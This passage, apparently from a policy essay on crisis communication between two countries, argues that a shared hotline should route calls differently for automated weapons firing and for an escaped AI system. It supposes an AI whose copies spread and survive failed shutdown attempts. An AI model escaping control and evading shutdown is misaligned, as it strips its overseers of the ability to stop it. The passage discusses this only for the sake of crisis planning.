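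The two countries could keep the broad title and still specify whom to call and what information to share in each case. If automated weapons have fired, the call should go to a military command centre, and the other side needs to know whether anyone ordered the firing, which units were involved and whether they have stopped. If an AI system has escaped, the other side needs to know where the copies are, how to recognise them and which attempts to shut them down have failed. That call should go to people who can disconnect servers and reach the company that built the model, and they may work for a different ministry or for none.
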